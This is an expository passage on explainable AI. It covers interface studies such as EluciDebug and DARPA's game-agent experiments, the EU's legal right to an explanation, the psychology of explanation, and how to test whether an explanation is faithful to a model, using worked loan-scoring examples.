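DARPA took its example of the whole process from *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* by Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), who wanted to help people correct a program that sorts email. An engineer might want a colleague's messages about hockey in one folder and his messages about work in another, long before she has enough examples to train the program. In explanatory debugging, she sees the reasons for each prediction and corrects the reasons as well as the prediction.

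Three of their principles concern the explanation. It should be sound, meaning that it describes the model truthfully, and complete, meaning that it doesn't omit important information about the model. It should also not overwhelm the reader, which can conflict with the other two aims. For example, an explanation that presents a neural network as if it were a decision tree is easier to follow but less sound, and one that presents a model with 10,000 inputs as if it used only the ten most important is less complete.

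The other principles concern corrections. People should be able to change the model through the explanation and undo any change. The program should always act on their feedback and show even the small effects of each correction.

Kulesza and colleagues reduced the conflict by choosing a model that was easy to explain. They used a naive Bayes classifier, which sorts messages by the words they contain, and limited it at first to ten words after their tests showed that 50 automatically chosen words worked no better. The two problems were not independent in this project, because the design of the interface influenced the choice of model.

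The classifier had two topics, hockey and baseball. It starts from the relative sizes of the two folders and multiplies by a ratio for each known word in the message:

odds of hockey = (hockey messages ÷ baseball messages) × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

Each ratio compares how common the word is in the two folders. Suppose there are six hockey messages and four baseball messages, so the odds of hockey start at 1.5. A new message contains "canadian", which is twice as common in the hockey folder, and "pitcher", which is four times as common in the baseball folder. The odds become 1.5 × 2 × ¼ = 0.75, which means a 43% chance of hockey, so the program predicts baseball.

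The prototype, EluciDebug, looked like an email program and displayed each part of this calculation. Beside a message, it showed the words behind the prediction, coloured by the topic they favoured and sized by how strongly they favoured it. Below the words, it showed the program's confidence and a bar chart of the folder sizes. Another panel listed every word the model used, with a bar for each topic. Users could add or remove words and drag the bars up or down.

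Dragging a bar changed the model itself. Naive Bayes normally adds one imaginary occurrence of every word to the real ones in each folder, so that unseen words don't get a probability of zero. Suppose each folder has 100 word occurrences in total. "Canadian" has 3 real occurrences and 1 imaginary one in the hockey folder, and 1 of each in the baseball folder, so its ratio is 4% ÷ 2% = 2. A user who thinks the word deserves more weight can drag its bar to raise the imaginary count for hockey from 1 to 5. The word then makes up 8 of 104 occurrences, or 7.7%, and its ratio rises to about 3.8. Because the hockey folder now has more occurrences, "pitcher" makes up a slightly smaller share of it, and that word's ratio falls from 0.25 to about 0.24. The message above now has a 58% chance of being about hockey, so its prediction changes, and a grey background draws the user's attention to the change.

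The researchers recruited 77 people with no more than an introductory course in programming and gave them 30 minutes to make the model's predictions as accurate as possible. The model began with five messages on each topic and had another 1,185 to sort. Forty people used EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, and could improve the model only by labelling messages as hockey or baseball.

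Afterwards, everyone answered questions about how such a program would classify twelve short messages. The researchers scored only the reasons people gave, because a correct prediction could have been a lucky guess. They also measured each model with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if the model puts messages under a topic where they don't belong or misses messages that do belong.

| Average result | EluciDebug | Version without explanations |
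|---|---|---|
| Understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| – obvious words, out of 8 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| – less obvious words, out of 8 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| – folder sizes, out of 8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

People who used EluciDebug understood the model better and improved it about twice as much with each action. They also rated their version as more helpful (4.8 versus 4.3 on a six-point scale), and the researchers found no evidence that using it felt like more work.

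The difference in understanding came mostly from words with no obvious link to a topic. But the EluciDebug group had a sheet during the questions that listed the important words, as the program had. Their score therefore shows that they could use the display, but not how much they would have remembered without it.

EluciDebug accurately showed the role of folder size with every prediction, yet most people in both groups answered every question about it incorrectly. Kulesza and colleagues could not tell whether the display was unclear or failed to attract attention. The folders also started at equal size, when folder size has no effect on the predictions, so people may have had little reason to notice it.

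The last row of the table complicates the result further. During the experiment, the model for the group without explanations was limited to ten automatically chosen words, while the EluciDebug group had added about 34 words of their own. When the researchers later used every word in the messages each group had labelled, the group without explanations had the better models, having labelled almost four times as many messages. But after equal numbers of actions, the group without explanations was never ahead. Explanations therefore helped people who could give only a little feedback, while plain labelling worked better for people who could do a lot of it.

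The comparison also can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the word controls, because the EluciDebug group had both and the other group had neither. Across both groups, people who understood the model better tended to have more accurate models, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

### No clear winner

Margaret Burnett, one of EluciDebug's designers, also belonged to a DARPA-funded team at Oregon State University that studied explanations of game-playing AI systems. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues reviewed the work in 2021 in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. Their first experiment compared four configurations of explanations for one system, so it comes closer to isolating the effect of the display than the EluciDebug test does.

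The system controlled a tank surrounded by four areas and had to choose which one to attack. One group saw no explanations. Another saw saliency maps, which marked the parts of the game the system was focusing on. A third saw bars for the different types of reward the system expected from each choice, and the last group saw both. The 124 participants followed 14 decisions, predicting each one before seeing it and any explanation. At the end, they wrote down how they thought the system worked.

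Only the group shown both displays described the system significantly better than the group shown neither. Reward bars were more helpful than saliency maps for predicting the system's decisions, but success varied widely between decisions in every group, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. A designer might therefore choose both displays to help users describe the system, but would have no dependable choice for helping them predict its decisions.

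Dodge and colleagues suspected that part of the difficulty came from the system, which chose its moves without an explicit model of how the game would unfold. They built another system, for a strategy game based on *StarCraft II*, that planned by searching a tree of possible moves and their predicted consequences. The tree was a sound and complete record of each decision, but it was far too large to read. After trying several designs, they settled on one that let users explore part of the tree at a time.

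They then compared the two kinds of system with 22 participants, using essentially the same interface for both. The interface could show predicted futures for the planning system but only a tree one step deep for the other, because an interface can display only what the model, or an analysis of it, provides. The 11 people who saw the planner's explanations used them in 48 statements about its reasoning, compared with 20 in the other group. The study was small, though, and while these counts show that people used the explanations, they don't establish whether their conclusions were right.

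The team's later experiments kept the same explanations but changed the procedure for using them. They adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s. Participants said what they thought should happen next, watched the game, described what had happened and why, and wrote down what they had learned. In the final experiment, people who used the review reported an average of 13.2 problems with the system, compared with 6.3 for people who had the same explanations without the review. Those who used the review also found more of the system's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

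So timing and questions can matter even when an explanation's content and form stay the same. That experiment had no group that did the review without explanations, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the questions alone.

These results are hard to apply to other settings. The Oregon State participants in the later studies were experienced gamers with no training in AI, while a loan officer has less time, different knowledge and more at stake. EluciDebug could list every word its model used, but a large neural network has no such list, and a chatbot's answer has no fixed set of moves to chart. A controlled comparison shows that one design worked better than another for particular people doing a particular task, so a bank that changes the task, the readers or the display needs to test again.

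### A right to an explanation

In the European Union, a company's explanations of its automated decisions must meet legal requirements as well as readers' needs. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The dispute behind the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria to refuse a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month.

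Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It argued that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that the information was wrong. The score CK received suggested very good credit, but according to the profiling behind the operator's decision, she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month.

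The Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the same formula for the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

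On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, however complex the calculation is. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. These requirements concern three different things, each needing its own kind of evidence.

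| What the ruling requires | What it concerns | How someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation describes the procedure and principles actually applied | The model | Compare the explanation with the calculation that produced the result |
| It is concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and is more than a bare formula or a list of every step | The interface | Examine what the company sends |
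| The person can understand which data the company used, give their view and contest the decision | The reader | Test whether people who receive such explanations can do these things |

The phrase "equal weighting" is short and plain, but it did not explain the decision against CK, and better wording would not have fixed that. The expert's formula, sent on its own, might have been accurate and still have left her unable to say what had counted against her.

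The requirement about the model is easy to meet for a simple scoring formula but much harder for a neural network, because a company may have only attributions or a simplified copy of the model, and these can be wrong about the case in question. The judgment doesn't settle whether such an approximation describes the principles "actually applied".

The Court said the Vienna court could accept, as sufficiently transparent and intelligible, an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce by rerunning its model with altered inputs, without finding out what happens inside. But a counterfactual describes the result of a procedure, so it may not be enough by itself to explain the procedure. The loan applicant who learns that $9,000 less debt would have been enough for approval still doesn't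 know that years in the job also counted.

The Court reasoned that people need to understand a decision to contest it, but it didn't require companies to check whether their explanations help people understand. A bank could have its lawyers approve an explanation letter without testing it on any applicants.

A clear explanation also doesn't let the person check that it is true. The Vienna court worried that companies could supply false information if the person had no way to check it, which is why the expert wanted CK to see other people's scores. Those scores are personal data, and the formula may be a trade secret. A company that objects on either ground must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

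Two newer EU laws contain related rights. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment and for a person to review it. The GDPR right in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so the directive may matter more to applicants when a loan officer makes the final decision.

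Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Some of this information, such as whether the loan officer was allowed to override the score, is about the organisation using the model and can't be found by analysing the network.

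According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but amendments postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The amended list of dates, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not postpone Article 86 itself, so on its wording the right seems to apply already. But the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, and the rules that classify systems are among those postponed, so applicants may be unable to make much use of it until the end of 2027.

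## Psychology of explanation: what people accept as an explanation and what it does to them

The psychology of explanation studies how people respond to explanations from any source, including teachers, repair manuals and machines. This includes how applicants interpret a bank's explanation letter, but many of the field's best-known experiments don't involve AI.

The EluciDebug experiment, like other interface studies, tested an artefact. It showed how well people understood one email program, and a different program might have given the opposite result. Two versions of the program were enough for this purpose. Psychological studies instead test claims about minds, for example that people overestimate how well they understand familiar devices. That claim should hold for zippers, toilets and loan software alike, so psychologists often ask about dozens of objects in one experiment.

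Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define explanation by its effect on the reader. They write that being an explanation "is not a property of statements, it is an interaction".

### What explanations are for

Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist at Princeton University, treats explanations as tools for learning. In her account, people look for explanations because a good one helps them predict or change what happens in new cases. Trying to explain something also encourages people to look for the general pattern behind it.

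Suppose the bank tells an applicant that their debts were $9,000 too high. This is true and useful to the applicant, but it won't help their sister, who has a different income. If the bank instead explains that each $1,000 of debt lowers the score by one point and each year in the job raises it by two, both can partly predict how their own applications would turn out. On Lombrozo's account, the second explanation better serves the purpose of an explanation.

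Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo that showed that a learner's goals determine what counts as a good explanation. If so, nobody can rank explanations without knowing what the reader wants to do with them.

People also want explanations for reasons that have little to do with prediction. Mueller and colleagues discuss the computer scientist Ed Felten's point that someone may understand how an algorithm works and still want an explanation of how it is consistent with the law or morality. An applicant who could predict every decision the bank makes might still ask why it is fair to count years in the same job.

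### Four findings about everyday explanation

The most influential attempt to bring this research into AI is *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by the computer scientist Tim Miller. He surveyed more than 250 social science publications and drew out four findings that he believed most AI researchers did not know about. He concentrated on everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened, rather than on scientific theories.

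**Explanations are contrastive.** People ask why one thing happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil. They often leave the foil unstated, even though the correct answer can depend on it.

Suppose the loan applicant from the earlier example, who scored 11, asks why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it. A correct answer is that they owe $25,000, while the average applicant owes $10,000. With average debts they would have scored 26 and got the loan. An average income or average time in the job would not have been enough.

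Now suppose they ask why the bank refused them when it approved their neighbour. The neighbour also earns $40,000, but owes $27,000 and has spent nine years in the same job, so the neighbour's score is 10 + 20 − 27 + 18 = 21. The correct answer is that the neighbour has been in the job six years longer, which is worth 12 points. Debt can't be the reason, because the neighbour owes more. Both answers describe the same formula and the same refusal, but an applicant who was comparing themselves with the neighbour might think the answer about debt was a lie.

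A counterfactual explanation would not answer the question about the neighbour, because it compares the applicant's case with an altered version of itself, not with the neighbour's. *Imaginative Thought* reports that researchers have produced several hundred algorithms for generating such explanations.

**People select causes.** The complete cause of the refusal includes the 10 points everyone starts with, all three inputs and their weights, the threshold of 20, and whatever led the bank to choose those numbers. Miller separates working out causes from explaining them to somebody. He reports that people rarely if ever expect a complete cause and instead choose one or two. He reviews several influences that bias this choice, including how abnormal a cause is, when it occurred, whether anyone could control it, and social norms.

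Debt stands out in this case because the applicant owes two and a half times the average. But an applicant who had recently changed jobs might settle on that as the reason, even though time in the job was the factor that lowered their score least relative to the average applicant's. This complicates the principle, which EluciDebug's designers followed, that an explanation should be complete. Readers may not want a complete explanation, but whoever shortens it for them decides which cause they will remember.

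**Explanations are social.** One person passes knowledge to another and adjusts it to what they think the other already believes. A loan officer explaining the refusal to a colleague can leave out the threshold, but the applicant may never have heard of it. Explaining too much can also do harm, because people who are told something they already understand may wrongly conclude that they had misunderstood it. Mueller and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include giving the right amount of information. An officer can notice a puzzled or impatient look and adjust, but a bank that sends everyone the same letter has to guess what applicants know.

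**Causes satisfy people more than probabilities do.** Suppose the bank writes that 30% of people with similar finances fail to repay. The applicant can accept the figure and still ask why. Miller argues that a statistical generalisation is unsatisfying unless it comes with a cause of the generalisation itself, for example that repayments on existing debts leave too little income for another loan. He grants that probability matters to whether an explanation is true, but argues that people find it less effective to hear about probabilities than about causes.

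Explaining a low score to a loan applicant is harder for a bank than it looks, because the applicant may want to know two different causes. The first is what lowered the score, which the bank can find by examining the model. The second is why people with large debts, for example, are less likely to repay, which is a fact about the world. A trained model may rely on a correlation that nobody can explain, in which case the bank cannot give the second cause. MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children also left out the reason for the rule, but physicians knew it.

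Miller's findings come largely from research on how people explain things to each other, so applying them to AI is partly a prediction. He supports it with de Graaf and Malle's argument that because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect the kind of explanation they would expect for human behaviour. This is plausible, but assigning such traits may also lead people to expect things that no accurate explanation can provide. For instance, an applicant might want to know a bank system's motive for rejecting them, when the system only added up points.

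### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can also be wrong about how well they understand something. In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday things before and after trying to explain them. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
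2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a can opener and a zipper.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, connecting the steps in a causal chain.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding of the items again.

The ratings fell, by an average of about half a standard deviation in two of Rozenblit and Keil's studies (effect size 0.49). Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

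Participants overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta), which suggests that they didn't lose confidence merely because they were tested. The usual explanation is that people have a rough theory of how a thing works and mistake it for detailed knowledge. They notice immediately when they can't name a capital, but even after a lifetime of using zippers, they may not realize they don't know how the teeth lock together until they have to write it down.

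Researchers still disagree about the details. Gaviria and Corredor first found a larger illusion for topics that people felt they ought to understand. They then tested 262 students on events in their country's history, giving some of them an extra memory task and less time while they made their first ratings. Neither the added load nor how desirable it was to know about the topic directly affected the illusion. In a later exploratory analysis, people who did worse on the memory tasks tended to have a larger illusion, but confirming this would take a new experiment.

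Education doesn't reliably correct the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor cite work by Fisher and Keil, who found that graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday topics. An engineer who studied machine learning may therefore overestimate how well they can explain a neural network.

Scientists have similar trouble with their own models. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that when a model predicts well, scientists wrongly feel they can explain what it predicts. One of their examples is Isaac Newton, who was asked in the 1690s which of three outcomes with dice was the most likely. Newton calculated the right answer, but his verbal explanation would have led to wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem.

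Shiffrin and colleagues' article is an essay and doesn't measure how common such mistakes are. It still gives interpretability researchers a reason to be careful, because a researcher can find a circuit that predicts a network's output and be wrong about why the circuit predicts it. The article also describes an illusion that affects the person explaining, who believes the listener has understood what they meant.

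A bank could use Rozenblit and Keil's procedure on its staff. Loan officers would rate how well they understand the scoring model, write down how it turns an applicant's debts into a score, and then rate their understanding again. If their ratings fell sharply, the bank should not have relied on the first ones.

### Knowing what it does and knowing how it works

Part of the illusion may come from the ambiguity of the question "How does this work?", which can be a request for instructions or for an explanation of the mechanism. Functional understanding is knowing what a device is for and how to operate it, while mechanistic understanding is knowing how its parts interact to produce what it does. Someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker wants functional understanding, not an explanation of short-range radio.

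Functional understanding is often enough to use a system well. People can ride a bicycle and notice that the chain is loose without knowing how the whole machine works. A loan officer who knows that 20 points means approval, and that the model is unreliable for people who have just moved to the country, can probably use the model well without knowing what any of its units compute. Mingels and Penders interviewed Dutch clinicians who developed this kind of practical expertise by experimenting with AI systems at work.

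People can make mistakes when they use one kind of understanding to judge the other. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) reviews several earlier signs of this confusion. Alter and colleagues found that people overestimated their understanding less when asked how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work than when asked how the pen works. In a study of political policies, people who had to explain how a policy worked then rated their own understanding lower, but people who listed reasons for the policy did not.

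Other evidence pointed the opposite way. Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their understanding higher for devices whose parts are mostly visible, such as bicycles, although visible parts should remind people of the mechanism. But such devices tend to have fewer parts, so they may be easier to understand.

Zemla and Corral asked 329 undergraduates how well they understood how each of 41 devices works. Half saw a picture of the whole device, and the others saw one with its parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces. A second experiment, with 381 undergraduates, used no pictures. Two groups saw an unrelated true-or-false statement with each device. One group's statements were about function, such as why people use alarm clocks, and the other's were about mechanism, such as how scars heal. A third group saw no statements.

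| What participants saw | Average rating of their understanding, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Picture of the whole device | 5.37 |
| Picture of the device's parts | 4.22 |
| Unrelated statements about function | 5.10 |
| Unrelated statements about mechanism | 4.84 |
| No statements or pictures | 5.11 |

The pictures of parts lowered the ratings for every one of the 41 devices except a spray bottle. The statements about mechanism had a similar but much smaller effect. People who saw statements about function gave almost the same ratings as people who saw none. This suggests that people think about function by default, although Zemla and Corral warn against relying heavily on the lack of a difference.

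Pictures of parts reduced the average rating by 1.15 points, and statements about mechanism reduced it by only 0.26. The comparison is rough because the participants were different, but much of the larger effect may have come from seeing unfamiliar parts, which gave people a good reason to lower their ratings. The smaller effect may also have another cause, since the statements about mechanism were harder and people may have lost some confidence after struggling with them. Confusion between function and mechanism can't explain the whole illusion either, because Rozenblit and Keil also found it for earthquakes and tides, which have no function.

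If these results carry over to AI, an interface that exposes a model's internal parts could make people feel they understand it less, even if it taught them something. That might be a healthy correction, but we don't know, because Zemla and Corral did not test whether people who gave lower ratings went on to look for more information.

People can also feel that they understand something better for bad reasons. Zemla and Corral cite experiments in which people rated their understanding of a neuroscience finding more highly when it came with pictures of brain activity than when a bar chart gave the same information. People who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". Others believed they understood a phenomenon better because they had heard that scientists understood it. Similarly,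 a bank that assures applicants that its engineers fully understand its model might make them feel that they understand it better, without telling them anything about it.

### Measuring what an explanation does

All this makes it risky to judge an explanation by asking people whether they understood it. The psychology team that DARPA funded proposed measuring six things separately, which Hoffman and colleagues set out in 2018. Their list adds goodness and curiosity to the measures in DARPA's original plan and leaves out the correction of errors.

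| Measure | What it is about | How a bank might measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness | Whether the explanation is well made, for example clear and precise | Independent researchers go through a checklist |
| Satisfaction | Whether users feel that they understand the system | Loan officers rate the explanation after using it |
| Mental model | What users actually understand | Officers predict the model's decisions on new cases and give their reasons |
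| Curiosity | What leads users to look for an explanation | Officers note what made them ask for each one |
| Trust | Whether users rely on the system when they should | Compare how often officers accept good and bad recommendations |
| Performance | How well the person and the system do together | Count the good and bad loans they approve |

Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that good and satisfying explanations help users form a good mental model, which should lead to appropriate trust and better performance. Measuring each of these separately lets researchers find out where the hypothesis fails. If it always held, a satisfaction questionnaire would be enough.

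Goodness and satisfaction are easy to confuse because the questions used to assess them are nearly the same. Researchers judge goodness by looking at the explanation alone, and they should not be the people who built the system. Users judge satisfaction after working with the system and receiving its explanations. A clear, precise explanation could still leave a loan officer unsatisfied if it addressed the wrong question.

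Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how much users feel they understand the system. Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated nearly the same thing before they had to explain anything. A high satisfaction score may therefore partly reflect the same illusion, and researchers need to measure users' mental models to detect it.

Measuring a mental model is more work. Mueller and colleagues recommend following the prediction tasks with interviews, but warn that experiments tacitly require participants to explain the system to themselves. Someone who has to justify twelve predictions will probably think harder about the model than someone who uses it in an ordinary week, so measuring people's understanding may improve it.

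#### How good is the satisfaction scale?

The satisfaction scale consists of short statements, such as that the explanation has sufficient detail or is useful to the user's goals. To check the scale, Hoffman and colleagues first asked 35 people at a meeting of DARPA's XAI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Most worked in computing or engineering, and only three called themselves psychologists. Many found one statement, about irrelevant details, confusing, and the team dropped it.

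The scale's reliability was 0.86, measured by Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with k statements, the formula is:

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the individual statements ÷ variance of the total score)

Suppose three people rate a statement 1, 3 and 5. If each gives a second statement the same rating, alpha is 1. If they rate the second statement 3, 1 and 5 instead, alpha falls to 0.67. Alpha is high when people who agree with one statement also agree with the others, and by the usual standards 0.86 is good for a short scale. But a high alpha shows only that the statements measure much the same thing, not that they measure satisfaction, let alone understanding.

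The team then tested whether scores on the scale differed between good and bad explanations. Experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how mobile phones find directions. The researchers wrote bad versions that were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Eight students and junior researchers from the team's institute rated the explanations. The good explanations received an average total of 42.75, compared with 30.00 for the bad ones.

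That is a large difference, but with eight raters it was only marginally significant. The reported p-value is below 0.08, which means a difference this large would occur by chance less than 8% of the time if the raters saw no difference in quality. Researchers usually require less than 5%. The paper also gives an F statistic of 0.455, which doesn't fit that p-value. An F of 4.55 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

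Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that raters probably noticed when an explanation was thin and partly wrong. Nobody tested whether raters would notice a well-written explanation that was false. None of the three topics was a trained model's decision, which readers would have more trouble checking against what they already know.

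### Doctors, patients and trust

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news article from November, describes a study that used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people standing in for patients, two groups with different goals and training. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations from AI, but the patient stand-ins reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual explanations.

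Patients' and physicians' shared preference for causes fits Miller's findings. The difference between the two groups fits the idea that what counts as a good explanation depends on a person's goals. Patients may want to know what would have to change for the diagnosis to be different, while physicians have to judge whether it makes medical sense. Satisfaction ratings don't show which explanations either group understood better, and people who imagine being ill may want different things from people who are ill.

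Explanations can affect people's trust in a system even when people learn little from them about how well it performs. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) asked 275 Spanish healthcare professionals to evaluate 16 scenarios involving clinical AI. The scenarios varied in three signals about outcomes, including the system's stated accuracy, and five about process, including its explainability, the familiarity of its interface and whether the clinical team agreed. Explainability had an estimated effect of 0.63 on trust, close to that of team consensus (0.64) and interface familiarity (0.71), compared with only 0.10 for stated accuracy.

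The measured effect of accuracy depends on how much accuracy differed between the scenarios, so a small effect doesn't show that clinicians hardly care about it. A fall from 95% to 60% would presumably have mattered more than a fall from 95% to 90%. Ríos-Díaz also reports that process signals accounted for 80.3% of the total effect, but there were five process signals and only three outcome signals, so process signals would have accounted for 62.5% even if all eight had mattered equally. The participants were also judging written scenarios, and might behave differently with a system they used every day.

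Clinicians varied widely in their initial trust in AI, and their demographics predicted very little of the difference. A hospital therefore couldn't use age or similar details alone to choose the right explanation for a clinician.

Training does seem to matter when people judge an explanation's content. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* is a university account of a 2026 study led by Orson Xu, in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. The polished explanations gave users an unearned sense of expertise. This effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training. When the AI is wrong, a patient may arrive at an appointment already convinced of the wrong diagnosis, and the doctor then has to find the right one and persuade the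 patient to accept it.

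## Faithful explanations and convincing explanations

A persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis can do harm, but an explanation of a correct decision can also mislead people if it gives a reason that played no part in the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that led the model to its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

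An explanation's faithfulness depends on how well it matches the model, whoever reads it, but its plausibility can vary between readers. The same explanation may convince a loan officer but not an applicant. Neither property depends on whether the decision was good. If the loan formula penalises debt too heavily, a faithful explanation still includes that penalty.

The bank could send the applicant who scored 11 any of these:

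| What the bank writes | Faithful to the formula? | Plausible to the applicant? |
|---|---|---|
| "You owe $15,000 more than our average applicant. If you owed the average amount, we would have approved the loan." | Yes | Yes |
| "w·x + b = 11 < 20, where w = (0.5, −1, 2), x = (40, 25, 3) and b = 10." | Yes | No |
| "You missed a credit card payment last year." | No | Yes |
| "You applied on a Tuesday." | No | No |

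If the applicant did miss a payment, they have no reason to doubt the letter, because people expect banks to care about missed payments. But the formula has no input for payment history, so the applicant could pay every bill on time for a year and get the same refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that situation.

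The equation is completely true, but few applicants could use it. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, use "quasi-explanation" for an explanation in terms foreign to the reader's field, such as weights and hidden layers. They also warn that the size of a weight depends on the units. If the bank measured income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the weight on income would fall from 0.5 to 0.0005, but the decisions would not change.

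Plausibility covers both how understandable an explanation is and how persuasive it is. In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) separate the two, using "explicitness" for how well the intended user can understand an explanation and "justification" for a reason to accept the decision, which need not be connected to how the system reached it. The missed payment is a justification in this sense.

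### Testing an explanation on the model

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers have to test the explanation against the model instead. In a deletion test, they remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. The loan formula can't run without an income, so removing income means replacing it with a substitute value, such as the average applicant's income.

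Suppose one explanation of the refusal ranks the inputs as debt, income, years in job, and another ranks them in the opposite order. Replacing them one after another gives these scores:

| Order of replacement | Start | After one | After two | After three | Average change from 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, income, years | 11 | 26 | 31 | 35 | 19.7 |
| Years, income, debt | 11 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 12.3 |
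| Random order, on average | 11 | 19 | 27 | 35 | 16.0 |

The ranking that starts with debt moves the score fastest, so it is the more faithful of the two. The opposite ranking moves it more slowly than a random one. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applied this test to explanations of 30 sales forecasts. Hiding the past figures the explanations ranked as important changed the forecasts much faster than hiding figures at random (p < 0.001).

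Researchers can also run the test in reverse, keeping only the inputs that the explanation names and replacing the rest. An explanation can do well on one test and badly on the other. Replacing the applicant's debt raises the score to 26 and reverses the refusal. But if the bank keeps the $25,000 of debt and replaces everything else, the score is 20 and the bank still lends, so the debt alone would not have caused the refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg call the measure based on removal comprehensiveness and the one based on keeping sufficiency.

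The choice of stand-in can also change which input matters more. The neighbour who got the loan also earns $40,000 but has spent nine years in the same job. Replacing income with zero changes the neighbour's score by 20 points, and replacing years in the job with zero changes it by 18. Using the average applicant's figures instead, the changes are 5 and 8 points respectively, so years in the job matter more than income.

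Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 images, and the methods' ranking depended on whether they filled the deleted pixels with zeros, noise or something else. They also proved that the ranking depends on the fill for simple weighted sums. Filling with zeros favours methods that multiply each weight by its input, which put debt first for our applicant (25 points). Adding random noise favours methods that use the weight alone, which put years in the job first (2 points per year).

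None of the usual stand-ins for the deleted parts of an image solved the problem. Those that removed more information also made the image less like the network's training data, so the output might have changed only because the image was unusual. Picard and colleagues propose generating a stand-in for each model that removes the information while keeping the image similar to the training data. Until researchers agree on a stand-in, a deletion score means little unless we know which one was used.

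Another approach is to create a case in which researchers know the correct explanation, which they rarely do for real data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that the outline of a bird in a photograph isn't necessarily the correct explanation of why a network recognised the bird, because the network may also have relied on the background.

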